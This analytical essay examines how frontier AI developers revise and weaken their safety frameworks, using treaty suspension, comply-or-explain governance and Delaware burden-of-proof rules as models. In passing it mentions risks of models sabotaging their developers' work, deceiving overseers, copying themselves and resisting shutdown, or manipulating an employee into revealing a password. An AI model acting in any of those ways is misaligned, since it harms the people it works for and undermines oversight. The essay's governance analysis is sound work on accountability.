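Lawyers also distinguish between ending an obligation and suspending it, a difference the debate about version 3.0 has mostly overlooked. Hungary argued that it had acted out of necessity to protect its environment. The International Court of Justice replied that necessity, even if Hungary could prove it, does not end a treaty but only excuses a state for not performing it while the necessity lasts. The treaty may be "dormant" during that time, but the duty to comply resumes as soon as the necessity ends.

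The Vienna Convention takes the same approach to impossibility. If performance is only temporarily impossible, a state may suspend the treaty but not terminate it. During the suspension, under Article 72 in the FCDO text, the parties must avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. American contract law is similar in substance. Under section 269 of the *Restatement*, temporary impracticability suspends a duty, and ends it only if performing later would be materially more burdensome than it would have been without the interruption.

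Nearly everything Anthropic complains of could be temporary. Stronger security may become achievable, the political climate may change, tests may improve, and rivals may decide to hold back. Such problems are grounds for suspending a commitment. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment in the text, suspended it while certain conditions lasted, and named the evidence that would bring it back into force, but it deleted the commitment instead. When Altman endorsed pacing the frontier seven months later, nothing in the policy obliged Anthropic even to consider restoring it.

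The promises in version 3.0 to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead, or to match careful competitors, partly serve as commitments that revive when circumstances change. But they apply in narrower circumstances and cover rivals' behaviour, not the other reasons for loosening the earlier commitment. If governments offered to help secure model weights, for example, no suspended commitment from Anthropic would come back into force.

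A duty not to obstruct a return to the suspended commitment would matter as much as the wording. Anthropic's research into stronger security fits that duty because it makes Level 4 protection easier to achieve later. Its support for regulation also fits, to a limited extent. Customer contracts or financing based on uninterrupted releases would not fit, because they would make a future pause harder than it was when the company suspended the commitment.

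Suspending a commitment also carries risks. A suspended commitment may still reassure people who do not read the notice of suspension, and a company that alone decides when an emergency has ended may never declare it over. Karnofsky also worried that staff would not know which of two sets of priorities to follow. A fixed expiry date would help with all three problems. If the suspension lapsed after a year unless the board publicly renewed it, with evidence that each condition still held, Anthropic would have to keep justifying the suspension, and staff would know which rule applied until then.

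## Comply or explain: departing from a rule and giving reasons

A suspension that lapses unless the board renews it would make an AI developer defend its position every year. Companies listed on the London Stock Exchange have faced a milder requirement since 1993. They may depart from a published code of corporate governance, but they must say where and why in their annual reports. Under a similar rule for safety frameworks, a developer could fall short of a requirement as long as it explained why to people who could act on a poor explanation.

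### The Cadbury Code

"Comply or explain" arose from a loss of confidence in company accounts. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Access the report* recounts how two British groups, Coloroll and Polly Peck, collapsed suddenly even though their published accounts had looked healthy. In May 1991, the stock exchange, the accountancy profession and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees company reporting, set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury.

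The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992) wrote a Code of Best Practice for the boards of listed companies. For example, it wanted most non-executive directors to be independent of the company and every board to have an audit committee of at least three members. Companies did not have to follow the code, but they had to state in the annual report whether they did, and to identify each area in which they did not and give reasons. Auditors checked the parts of this statement that they could verify objectively, and the stock exchange could publicly censure a company that failed to make the statement.

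Cadbury's committee preferred a voluntary code to a law. It thought a statute would set a minimum standard, and that boards would be more likely to follow its letter than its spirit. A voluntary code could set a higher standard, because a company with unusual circumstances could decline a provision and explain why. The committee also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not support the code.

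Shareholders were to judge the explanations. If a company's founder insisted on being both chairman and chief executive, the company would explain this in its report, and shareholders who were not persuaded could vote against the directors or sell their shares.

### What an explanation should contain

European Union law later required listed companies to say which parts of their governance code they depart from and why. Many of the explanations were poor, so the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 9 April 2014 on the quality of corporate governance* (2014), numbered 2014/208/EU, set out what a good one contains. The recommendation is guidance and does not bind companies. For each departure, it asks a company to:

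- explain in what manner it has departed from the provision;
- describe its reasons;
- describe how it took the decision internally;
- say when it expects to comply, if the departure is limited in time; and
- describe any measure it has taken instead, and how that measure serves the purpose of the provision or of the code.

Suppose a company has only two people on its audit committee. "The board considers the present arrangement appropriate for a company of our size" is barely a reason and covers nothing else on the list. An adequate explanation might say that the third member resigned in March and that the board decided in April, after consulting the auditors, not to rush the replacement. It might add that the board expects to appoint someone by December and that all the independent directors will review the accounts together until then.

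The European Commission also asks companies to avoid standardised language. It accepts that departing from a code can sometimes be the better choice, so it asks what measure the company took instead. Its question about how the company made the decision is easier to overlook, but the answer can show whether anyone with independent judgement examined the reasons before the company published them.

### How shareholders have used it

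FRC's *UK responds to European Commission's Recommendation on the quality of corporate governance* cites a 2014 survey by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, in which 94 per cent of the 350 largest listed companies followed all or nearly all of the British corporate governance code. The FRC says the flexibility of comply or explain makes it possible to set more demanding standards than hard rules could.

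Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 non-financial British companies for *Corporate governance in the UK: Is the comply or explain approach working?* (2010). Compliance rose between 1998 and 2004, but companies that departed from the code often gave a generic explanation, and some gave none.

Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li examined large companies that repeatedly departed from the code in *"Comply or Explain": market discipline and non-compliance with the Combined Code* (2006). Their evidence suggested that investors tolerated departures more readily when the share price had done well. Investors who judge a company by its returns have little need to read its explanations, which gives the company little reason to write good ones.

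Outside Britain, the European Commission noted that few member states had a body that checked whether explanations were complete. It saw gradual improvement by 2014, but Britain's FRC was still publishing advice on how to write a convincing explanation in 2021. The duty to explain seems to have done more to make companies comply than to make them explain well. That effect is still useful, because an AI developer that had to defend each shortfall in public might find it easier to meet the requirement.

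### A code, an audience and comparable reports

Comply or explain depends on a code that the company did not write and cannot amend. The Cadbury committee recommended that its sponsors appoint a new committee by June 1995 to consider whether the code needed updating, and the Combined Code replaced the Cadbury code in 1998. An AI developer writes its own safety framework, so it can revise the framework as well as depart from it.

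A shared code could draw on existing criteria and company frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A framework combining the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to a working shared code because it sets criteria for every signatory's framework. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

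Comply or explain also works only if the people judging the explanations have power over the company. Shareholders elect the directors, and governance codes exist largely to protect shareholders, so a bad departure would hurt the same people who judge the explanation. Safety frameworks mainly protect the public, who have no vote at a developer's annual meeting. Shareholders do have a vote, but they could lose a great deal of money in a pause and would bear only a small part of the harm if the developer wrongly went ahead. If investors excuse departures from their own protections when returns are good, they are unlikely to be strict about rules that protect other people. Employees, large customers and regulators are better candidates to judge explanations, though none of them can replace the board.

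Finally, the audience needs disclosures it can compare. British companies report every year against the same provisions and address each departure separately. AI developers define their own thresholds, revise their frameworks when they choose, and describe the revisions in very different ways. Anthropic has published redlines (marked-up copies showing every change) for five revisions of the RSP. xAI has published no account of any of its revisions.

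### Weakened without a stated reason

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both weakened some commitments without a clear justification. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had promised that its safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" as testing continued. In September 2025, it changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". In the same revision, it replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

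Stelling and colleagues accept that such changes may correct a badly set commitment or affect only what a company publishes, not what it does. They object that outsiders cannot tell adaptation from weakening when the company gives no reasons. They name RSP 3.0 as an exception, because Anthropic published extensive reasoning with it.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of this change readers could learn about from the developers themselves. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the published versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, who had to act, how firmly the developer was bound or what followed from a test result. For the eight pairs where the developer had published an account of the revision,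 Zhu asked whether someone reading only that account would know that a commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Three changes show how the coding works:

| Developer | What changed | What the developer's account says | Zhu's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Models at the "high" risk threshold went from no release to release with sufficient mitigations | The measure changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
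| Microsoft | Discussions of how to improve the framework went from every six months to at least every twelve | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partially announced |
| OpenAI | A commitment to continue enabling outside research and government access became a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | Nothing, in a list of twelve changes | Silent |

Of 392 material changes, 36 per cent were announced, 34 per cent were partially announced and 30 per cent were not announced. Partial announcements can mislead readers as well as leave out information. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research used to include a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The company removed the figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

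Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found that about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and when they are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Zhu also found that developers failed to fully announce 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. Almost all of this difference comes from partial announcements, since developers left out 33 per cent of weakenings altogether and 30 per cent of strengthenings. This suggests that developers announce weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, rather than hiding them.

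The numbers also depend on judgement. Claude models did the first round of coding and checked it, Zhu settled the disputes, and no second person coded anything independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that were wholly silent fell from 53 to 30 per cent, while the share not fully announced fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The share not fully announced is therefore more dependable, though it drops to 49 per cent when changes are counted by section of the framework instead of by commitment.

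Some of Zhu's individual codes are also open to dispute. Zhu lists Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment as silently replaced in version 2.0 by a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". But Anthropic still promised in version 2.2 to pause training in some circumstances, so the commitment had not disappeared, though it had become narrower and harder to find.

A longer account of a revision isn't always more informative. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to about 14,000 words and contains three discrete items. OpenAI's account of its 2025 revision has twelve items in about 2,000 words, and it announced a larger share of the changes. A redline is more complete than a prose account. The redline for version 3.1 of the RSP marks all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's prose summaries did not clearly identify. Critics of the May 2025 change to the insider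 footnote likewise had both wordings, so they could argue about the substance. But a redline doesn't give reasons or show which edits matter, so readers also need an explanation.

### Legal duties to justify a change

Zhu describes two legal regimes that now cover revisions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Stelling and colleagues add that the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

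Zhu objects that a developer can satisfy both duties without identifying each commitment it has changed, and proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. This seems a modest demand, since the developer's own staff drafted the changes.

The duties may also not cover the documents people argue about. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with these laws, and revised it on 2 March 2026, six days after version 3.0 of the RSP took effect. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". This is a reason of sorts, but readers cannot tell from it whether the tiers became stricter or looser. Zhu could not check, because Anthropic had removed the earlier texts from the site that hosted them. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud would probably have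 classified the entry as a standard explanation.

### Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0

Anthropic's announcement of RSP 3.0 is much more detailed than that entry. The European Commission's recommendation is a fair test of whether an explanation gives outsiders what they need, although it concerns company boards and Anthropic was not obliged to follow it.

| Element | What Anthropic's announcement contains | Met? |
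|---|---|---|
| Manner of departure | Describes separate lists for Anthropic and the industry, and "more realistic unilateral commitments"; does not mention pausing | Partly |
| Reasons | Ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company may be unable to build | Yes |
| How the company decided | Nothing | No |
| Duration | No end date, and no suggestion that the change is temporary | Does not apply, on Anthropic's account |
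| Substitute measure | The Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports, and outside review in some circumstances | Partly |

The reasons are the best part, because they are specific to Anthropic and the company admits that parts of its original plan did not work. They may or may not be good enough, but a reader can at least argue with them. Most British companies in Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud's study seem not to have given reasons that a reader could argue with.

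The announcement is much weaker on what changed. A reader who had never seen the old policy could finish it without learning that Anthropic had once promised to stop if its safeguards were not ready. Zhu still codes the removal of this pause commitment as announced, because Anthropic says that it is loosening its unilateral commitments as a class. That coding is generous, since the pause commitment was the most important one in the document. Zhu codes 27 of version 3.0's 86 material changes as wholly silent. One removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another replaced the commitments on security audits with less specific language in the compliance framework. Anthropic also published no redline for this revision, the largest it has made, although it has published one for every other revision since version 2.2.

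Anthropic said little about how it decided to restructure the policy, writing only that "we are choosing" to do so. It did not say in the announcement what the Long-Term Benefit Trust advised, whether anyone proposed keeping a narrower pause commitment, or why the company rejected that option. Karnofsky's essay gives some of the history, but he wrote it in a personal capacity.

The substitutes serve some of the old policy's purposes better than others. Anthropic says the RSP had pushed its staff to build safeguards faster, and explains how public goals with published grades are meant to do the same. But the pause commitment was also meant to keep risk below an acceptable level if those efforts failed. Anthropic can use a Risk Report to tell the public that the risk has become too high, but the report does not lower the risk, and Anthropic does not explain what would lower it.

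### Departing from a rule and removing it

When a British company departs from a provision of the governance code, the provision stays in place, and the next year the company must again comply or explain. Its reasons may have weakened by then, or its shareholders may have lost patience. Other companies' reports also show whether the provision is as impractical as the company claims.

Suppose a founder who is both chairman and chief executive could delete the code's provision that separates the two jobs. The company would explain the deletion once and then comply fully with the rest of the code, so a shareholder who bought shares five years later would see no departure to ask about. A removal therefore needs a stronger explanation than a departure. A company departing from a rule has to show that the rule does not suit its present circumstances, but a company removing one should also show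 that the rule would be wrong in the future, even if the original reasons no longer hold.

Anthropic's explanation seems mostly to support departing from the rule rather than changing it, since nearly all the conditions Anthropic complains of could be temporary. The old policy had an escape clause that allowed departures, and using it would have kept a written rule that Anthropic still had to answer to.

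Version 3.0 restores part of what the removal took away. According to the announcement, Risk Reports will address any gaps between Anthropic's current safeguards and its recommendations for the whole industry. These include security at RAND Level 4, so as long as Anthropic falls short of that level, it should have to explain why every three to six months. This is the closest thing to comply or explain in any of the policies discussed here. In one respect it improves on the old RSP, which required Anthropic to defend a shortfall only once a model reached the relevant threshold. However, Anthropic wrote the recommendations and can revise them, so it could avoid having to explain a gap by lowering them to match its own practice.

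## Moving a risk out of the framework into another policy

A developer can also stop having to explain a shortfall by removing the risk from its safety framework. It may say that other documents will cover the risk, such as its usage rules, its guidelines for model behavior, or a document written to comply with the law. The new document may cover the risk just as well, so this relocation is a loosening only if the developer has to do less about the risk afterwards.

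Suppose a railway keeps a list of faults that stop a train from leaving the depot. It then takes worn brakes off the list and points out that the drivers' handbook has a chapter on braking. The handbook may be excellent, but nobody now has to inspect the brakes before the train leaves.

### What a risk can lose when it moves

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework illustrates what a company commits to when it lists a risk in its framework. OpenAI calls the listed risks Tracked Categories and sets capability thresholds for each. Before releasing a new frontier model, it tests the model in these categories, and its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. For major releases, OpenAI also publishes its evaluations for each category.

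A tracked risk has a threshold, a test before release, a named group that must consider the result, a power to stop the release, and a public report. If the risk moves to another document, the developer can drop any of these and still say it has a policy on the risk.

Zhu found eight commitments that had left a framework and survived only in a companion document or in non-binding recommendations. Developers had fully announced only two of these moves. In one of the others, Anthropic's old RSP had called for plans to audit its security, which were expected to include independent validation of its risk assessments, sampling of its controls and tests by leading experts. The nearest equivalent in its compliance document is a statement that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Zhu counts all eight moves as weakenings, but some may not be, because a commitment can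 gain legal force when it moves.

### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's framework

In the first version of the Preparedness Framework (the Beta), OpenAI tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It graded models on each from low to critical. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025), published two months before the change, explains that the company could continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or below with safeguards in place, and could release it only if it scored "medium" or below. OpenAI could therefore have had to hold back a model purely because it was too persuasive.

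In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in the second version of its framework that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It said it would handle them through its Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It would also keep studying how persuasive its models were. OpenAI said many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it was supporting state legislation on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

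The new criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion fails to meet, though it pointed to its definition of severe harm: the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Severity and the last criterion are probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, since propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it.

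Those are reasonable grounds for not tracking persuasion. However, OpenAI also created a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It put nuclear and radiological weapons on this list, saying it could not fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Persuasion is on neither list. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had thought the inclusion of persuasion was one of the best things about the first version, partly because other companies' frameworks left it out.

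Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI governance at RAND Europe, was more neutral. He told Fortune that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators or address it through its existing guidelines, and that it was not yet clear how this would work in politics.

The old category measured how persuasive a model could be, which OpenAI needed to know before release in case its other protections failed. The substitutes serve different purposes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the behaviour the company is aiming for, and an October 2025 edition still warned that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it. A ban on political campaigning deters honest customers, but someone running a covert campaign will ignore it. Investigations can catch such a person, but only after the model is available.

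Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. Because the threshold requires severe harm, manipulation fits within a framework meant for extreme risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction.

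### How persuasive models are and what harm that could do

Whether OpenAI was right to drop persuasion from its framework depends on how persuasive models are and on whether a very persuasive model could cause severe harm. Even the first question was unsettled when OpenAI made the change. Krishna told Fortune that AI's persuasive capabilities in politics were "still a contested issue".

OpenAI could not easily have excluded persuasion on the grounds that it can't be measured, since the first version of its framework had a scale for persuasion and the company said it would keep studying the risk. The risk would also be hard to dismiss as nothing new, because a persuasive model can argue in as many conversations at once as its operator can pay for.

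However, even a very persuasive model would not necessarily pose a risk of severe harm in OpenAI's sense. To cause thousands of deaths, someone would have to use it for a purpose such as turning people against a vaccine during an epidemic, reach a very large audience, and do much more damage than existing propaganda does. A high score in an experiment would not show that the model poses this risk, because the participants have agreed to take part, whereas a propagandist has to win people's attention first.

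Persuasion may be most dangerous as part of another kind of attack. For example, a model could talk an employee into giving up a password, which doesn't require changing public opinion. OpenAI's framework covers some of these risks. Its Research Category for long-range autonomy includes tricking people in this way, and another Research Category includes deceiving a model's overseers. But OpenAI could study those abilities without testing how well a model persuades the general public.

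OpenAI could therefore reasonably doubt in April 2025 that persuasion met its criteria, but persuasion may meet them as models improve. OpenAI committed to reviewing its categories periodically or when it learned significant new information, and it has been rewriting the framework since August 2026.

### Manipulation returns in a compliance document

Thirteen months after dropping persuasion, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with California's SB 53 and the EU Code. This document covers four risks, including harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example to interfere in an election. It also sets a much lower threshold for harm, counting risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI had to address manipulation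 because the EU Code names it as a risk, so including it does not show that OpenAI had changed its mind.

OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each risk except manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This has some merit, because a covert campaign involves many accounts acting together over time, which OpenAI can look for in its records but would not see by testing a model on its own. But monitoring comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and OpenAI cannot monitor a stolen copy.

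### Nuclear, radiological and cyber risks at Anthropic

Anthropic's case is less clear, because the company never said it was moving the risks to another policy. Williams and Freund noticed that RSP 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation, and that it also dropped the references to cyber operations. Under the old policy, nuclear and radiological weapons shared thresholds with chemical and biological ones, so a model that could significantly help a novice make any of them would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had never made cyber operations a formal category or set a threshold for them. It had listed them among the capabilities it promised to investigate because they might need stronger safeguards.

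Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic already covered them elsewhere. In December 2025, two months before version 3.0, it published its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. Anthropic describes this document as covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of sabotage and loss of control. The document includes capability tiers for these risks, Anthropic's approach to mitigating them, and its procedures for protecting model weights and responding to incidents. According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic added "nascent" tiers for harmful manipulation in March 2026.

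When Anthropic introduced the compliance framework, it said that the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and would reflect best practice even where that went beyond the law. But the compliance framework now covers more than the RSP on nuclear, radiological and cyber risks. Anthropic (2026) describes this difference in an overview of its commitments, updated in July, but does not explain it.

The compliance framework has legal force. Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025) explains that a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and must not make materially false or misleading statements about complying with it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that whistleblowers can go to court over retaliation. Anthropic praised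 the law for ensuring that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Anthropic could drop nuclear weapons from the RSP without giving a reason, but it would probably have to publish a justification for making the same change to the compliance framework.

Anthropic also acts on cyber risks, even though the RSP has no threshold for them. Its safeguards restrict some uses of its models, and it gave access to its Mythos Preview model first to selected partners for defensive security work, then to more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software. A company can evidently control access to a risky model without listing the risk in its framework, but outsiders cannot tell from the RSP what level of ability would lead Anthropic to do so again. OpenAI did have a published threshold for cyberattacks in August 2026, so people could compare its pause in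 work on Astra with what it had promised.

### An equivalence check

To check whether moving a risk to another policy has weakened a commitment, one can list what the old document required for that risk and look for each requirement in the new one. The table does this for persuasion at OpenAI, before and after the compliance document appeared, and for nuclear and radiological weapons at Anthropic. The last column is based on Anthropic's published description of its compliance framework.

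| Function | Persuasion at OpenAI, from April 2025 | Manipulation at OpenAI, from May 2026 | Nuclear and radiological weapons at Anthropic, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None; previously a scale from low to critical | No tiers defined | Tiers of capability |
| Test before release | Not required by the framework | OpenAI prefers monitoring after release | Evaluation against the tiers; timing not stated |
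| Decision-maker | None named; previously the Safety Advisory Group and company leadership | Safety Advisory Group advises | None named |
| Power to stop a release | None tied to persuasion | Yes in general, but no tier to trigger it | None stated |
| Public reporting | No required report on persuasion | Model reports | Transparency reports and reasons for material changes |
| Legal force | None | Yes | Yes |

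OpenAI's first move fails the check on every function. The company's compliance document restores some reporting and adds legal force, but OpenAI could still release an extremely persuasive model without having set a limit on persuasiveness.

Anthropic's move looks better. Nuclear and radiological weapons still have thresholds, now with legal force, and cyberattacks have tiers that they never had in the RSP. It is unclear whether reaching a tier would stop a release, but the move may not be the cause, because version 3.0 also removed the general pause commitment for the risks that stayed in the RSP. Anthropic's main failing was that it did not publicly explain why it had taken some risks out of the RSP, though it did say which risks the compliance framework covers.

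### The case for a short list

The best argument for moving a risk to another policy is that a framework for catastrophic risks loses its force if it covers everything. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Companies often have only days or weeks to test a finished model, and each extra category takes time from the others. If the same procedure could stop a release over either a biological weapon or a misleading advertisement, staff would meet many minor alarms and might start treating every alarm as routine. Some harms also need different tools, and few people would want a company to handle spam through the same committee that considers pandemics.

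This is a good argument for keeping the list short and moving some risks off it. But it doesn't justify handling a risk less carefully after the move. It is also weaker for persuasion than for spam, because persuasion could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe even if it rarely causes one alone. Keeping persuasion as a sixth Research Category would have taken little of the Safety Advisory Group's time. OpenAI could have promised to measure it before each major release and named a result that would make it a Tracked Category again. There was already a precedent, because OpenAI lists conversion to a Tracked Category as its response for one Research Category, a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

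## Tests for telling recalibration from backsliding

A developer that lowers a safety requirement will almost always say that the requirement was badly set. If that is true, the change is a recalibration, but if the requirement had merely become inconvenient, it is backsliding. Outsiders cannot see a developer's motives, so they need signs they can check. People also disagree about what to conclude when those signs are mixed.

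### The burden of proof

Karnofsky welcomes close scrutiny of revisions, but he wants people to judge each one on its merits, without presuming that a loosening is bad or that it is fine. He thinks that a presumption against loosening makes companies afraid to admit mistakes, so bad rules stay in force, and that it also leads companies to promise less in the first place. He writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first RSP if he had thought Anthropic could not honourably loosen it.

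Critics want a presumption against loosening because the developer benefits from loosening a commitment and holds most of the evidence. Outsiders trying to learn whether Anthropic could have secured its model weights, for example, have to rely largely on Anthropic's account of what it tried. In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz similarly complains that, under the new policy, Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as one.

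An invented example shows how much depends on what outsiders can check. Suppose half of all loosenings are recalibrations and half are backsliding. Developers publish a plausible reason for 95 per cent of the recalibrations and 80 per cent of the backsliding, because their staff can usually think of one. A plausible reason then raises the chance that a loosening is a recalibration only from 50 to 54 per cent (0.95 divided by 0.95 + 0.80). For an outsider who initially put the chance at 25 per cent, it rises to 28. Now suppose an independent reviewer with access to the evidence would endorse 90 per cent of recalibrations and 20 per cent of backsliding. The reviewer's endorsement raises the chance from 50 to 82 per cent. Karnofsky's approach works well with such a reviewer, but people who try to judge the merits from the published reason alone end up roughly where they started, so their conclusions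 depend heavily on their initial estimates.

Critics can also argue that outsiders should start with a probability below 50 per cent that a loosening is legitimate. Zhu found that about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. No single company accounts for this pattern, since weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions and their overall share stays between 67 and 78 per cent whichever developer is left out. If the early frameworks had been too lax as often as too strict, one might expect the share to be closer to half.

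But as Zhu notes, no theory predicts that revisions will be symmetrical, and Karnofsky's history of the RSP gives a reason they might not be. He supported including requirements that he doubted anyone could meet in time, and most corrections to policies written that way will be loosenings. The figures justify some suspicion of loosenings in general, but many could still be recalibrations.

Loosening a commitment can also cause harm that the company has little reason to consider. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will now lower their own commitments without offering more transparency in return. Karnofsky replies that no frontier developer was going to pause for long under such a policy, so little is lost if they all admit it. He may be right about pausing, but his argument doesn't cover requirements that companies were meeting,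 which a competitor could also drop while citing Anthropic's example.

American company law handles this kind of conflict of interest through the burden of proof. In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems* (1994), the Supreme Court of Delaware held that a controlling shareholder who buys out the other shareholders must normally prove that the deal is fair. If a committee of independent directors has approved the deal, the burden passes to whoever challenges it. Alcatel, which controlled Lynch, had negotiated with such a committee but had also threatened to bypass it with a lower offer. The court decided that the committee had not been free to refuse, so the burden stayed with Alcatel. Alcatel later won the case by proving that the price was fair.

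A presumption like this would suit safety frameworks. A developer could still loosen a requirement, and would have less to prove if it gave someone independent the power to refuse the change. It could also admit a mistake and successfully justify the change, which answers Karnofsky's first worry. His second worry remains, because companies that expect to defend every loosening may promise less. But if Anthropic had published a less ambitious policy in 2023 and kept to it, recruits and legislators would have known then what they learned in 2026.

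### Eight questions

The table turns the arguments about particular loosenings, and the models from law and governance, into questions that an outsider could try to answer.

| Test | Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | What has the developer learned since it wrote the old text, and which assumption did that overturn? | Treaty and contract law; planned adaptation in regulation |
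| Early announcement | How long before the requirement would have applied did the developer announce the change? | AI (Anthropic's defence of version 3.0); legal notice periods |
| Execution | Would the developer have loosened the requirement even if it could have met it on time? | AI (Anthropic's Roadmap) |
| Acknowledgement | Could someone who read only the developer's announcement tell what it no longer has to do? | AI (Zhu); comply or explain |
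| Substitute | What now does the job that the old requirement did? | Comply or explain |
| Independent approval | Could someone who gains nothing from the change have refused it? | Company law |
| Symmetry | Does the developer also tighten its policy when evidence points to greater danger? | Planned adaptation in regulation |
| Reversal | Will the requirement return if the reason for dropping it no longer holds? | Treaty and contract law on suspension |

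A developer that knows people will ask these questions can prepare for them, and some are much easier to prepare for than others.

### Evidence and timing

Developers can easily claim that new evidence justifies loosening a commitment. AI changes so quickly that a developer revising a two-year-old policy can always point to something it has learned, and developers largely decide which studies to run. Outsiders should therefore ask for a specific finding, its date, and the assumption in the old policy that it contradicts.

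Judging a revision also requires knowing which reason decided it. Karnofsky writes that people tell different stories about what changed before version 3.0 because they had different ideas of what the first policy was for. He mainly blames flaws in that policy's design, whereas the company's announcement gives more weight to politics and the need for collective action. He believes both accounts are honest, but a finding that supports one may be irrelevant to the other.

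Timing is harder to fake. If a developer loosens a requirement long before it applies, critics have time to object and the developer is under less immediate pressure. Anthropic says it restructured the RSP before its models reached the higher levels. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for this, although he thinks it broke important promises. He considers an open change in advance much better than a silent one just before a release. Karnofsky likewise thinks a last-minute change would have done more to encourage a race to the bottom.

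Anthropic dropped the pause at the higher levels early, but another requirement it dropped that day was close to applying. The old policy required the company to make an affirmative case on misalignment once a model reached the lower of the two AI-research thresholds. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the requirement. Anthropic had still addressed the subject publicly, in a report published on 10 February about the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

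A developer can also make an announcement look early, because it decides when a model has crossed a threshold. If it delays that decision until it has changed the commitment, the old requirement never applies.

### Failure to execute

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it will try to avoid making its goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". It logs each change there and keeps the earlier wording in *Previous goals* (2026), so outsiders can apply this test to actual changes.

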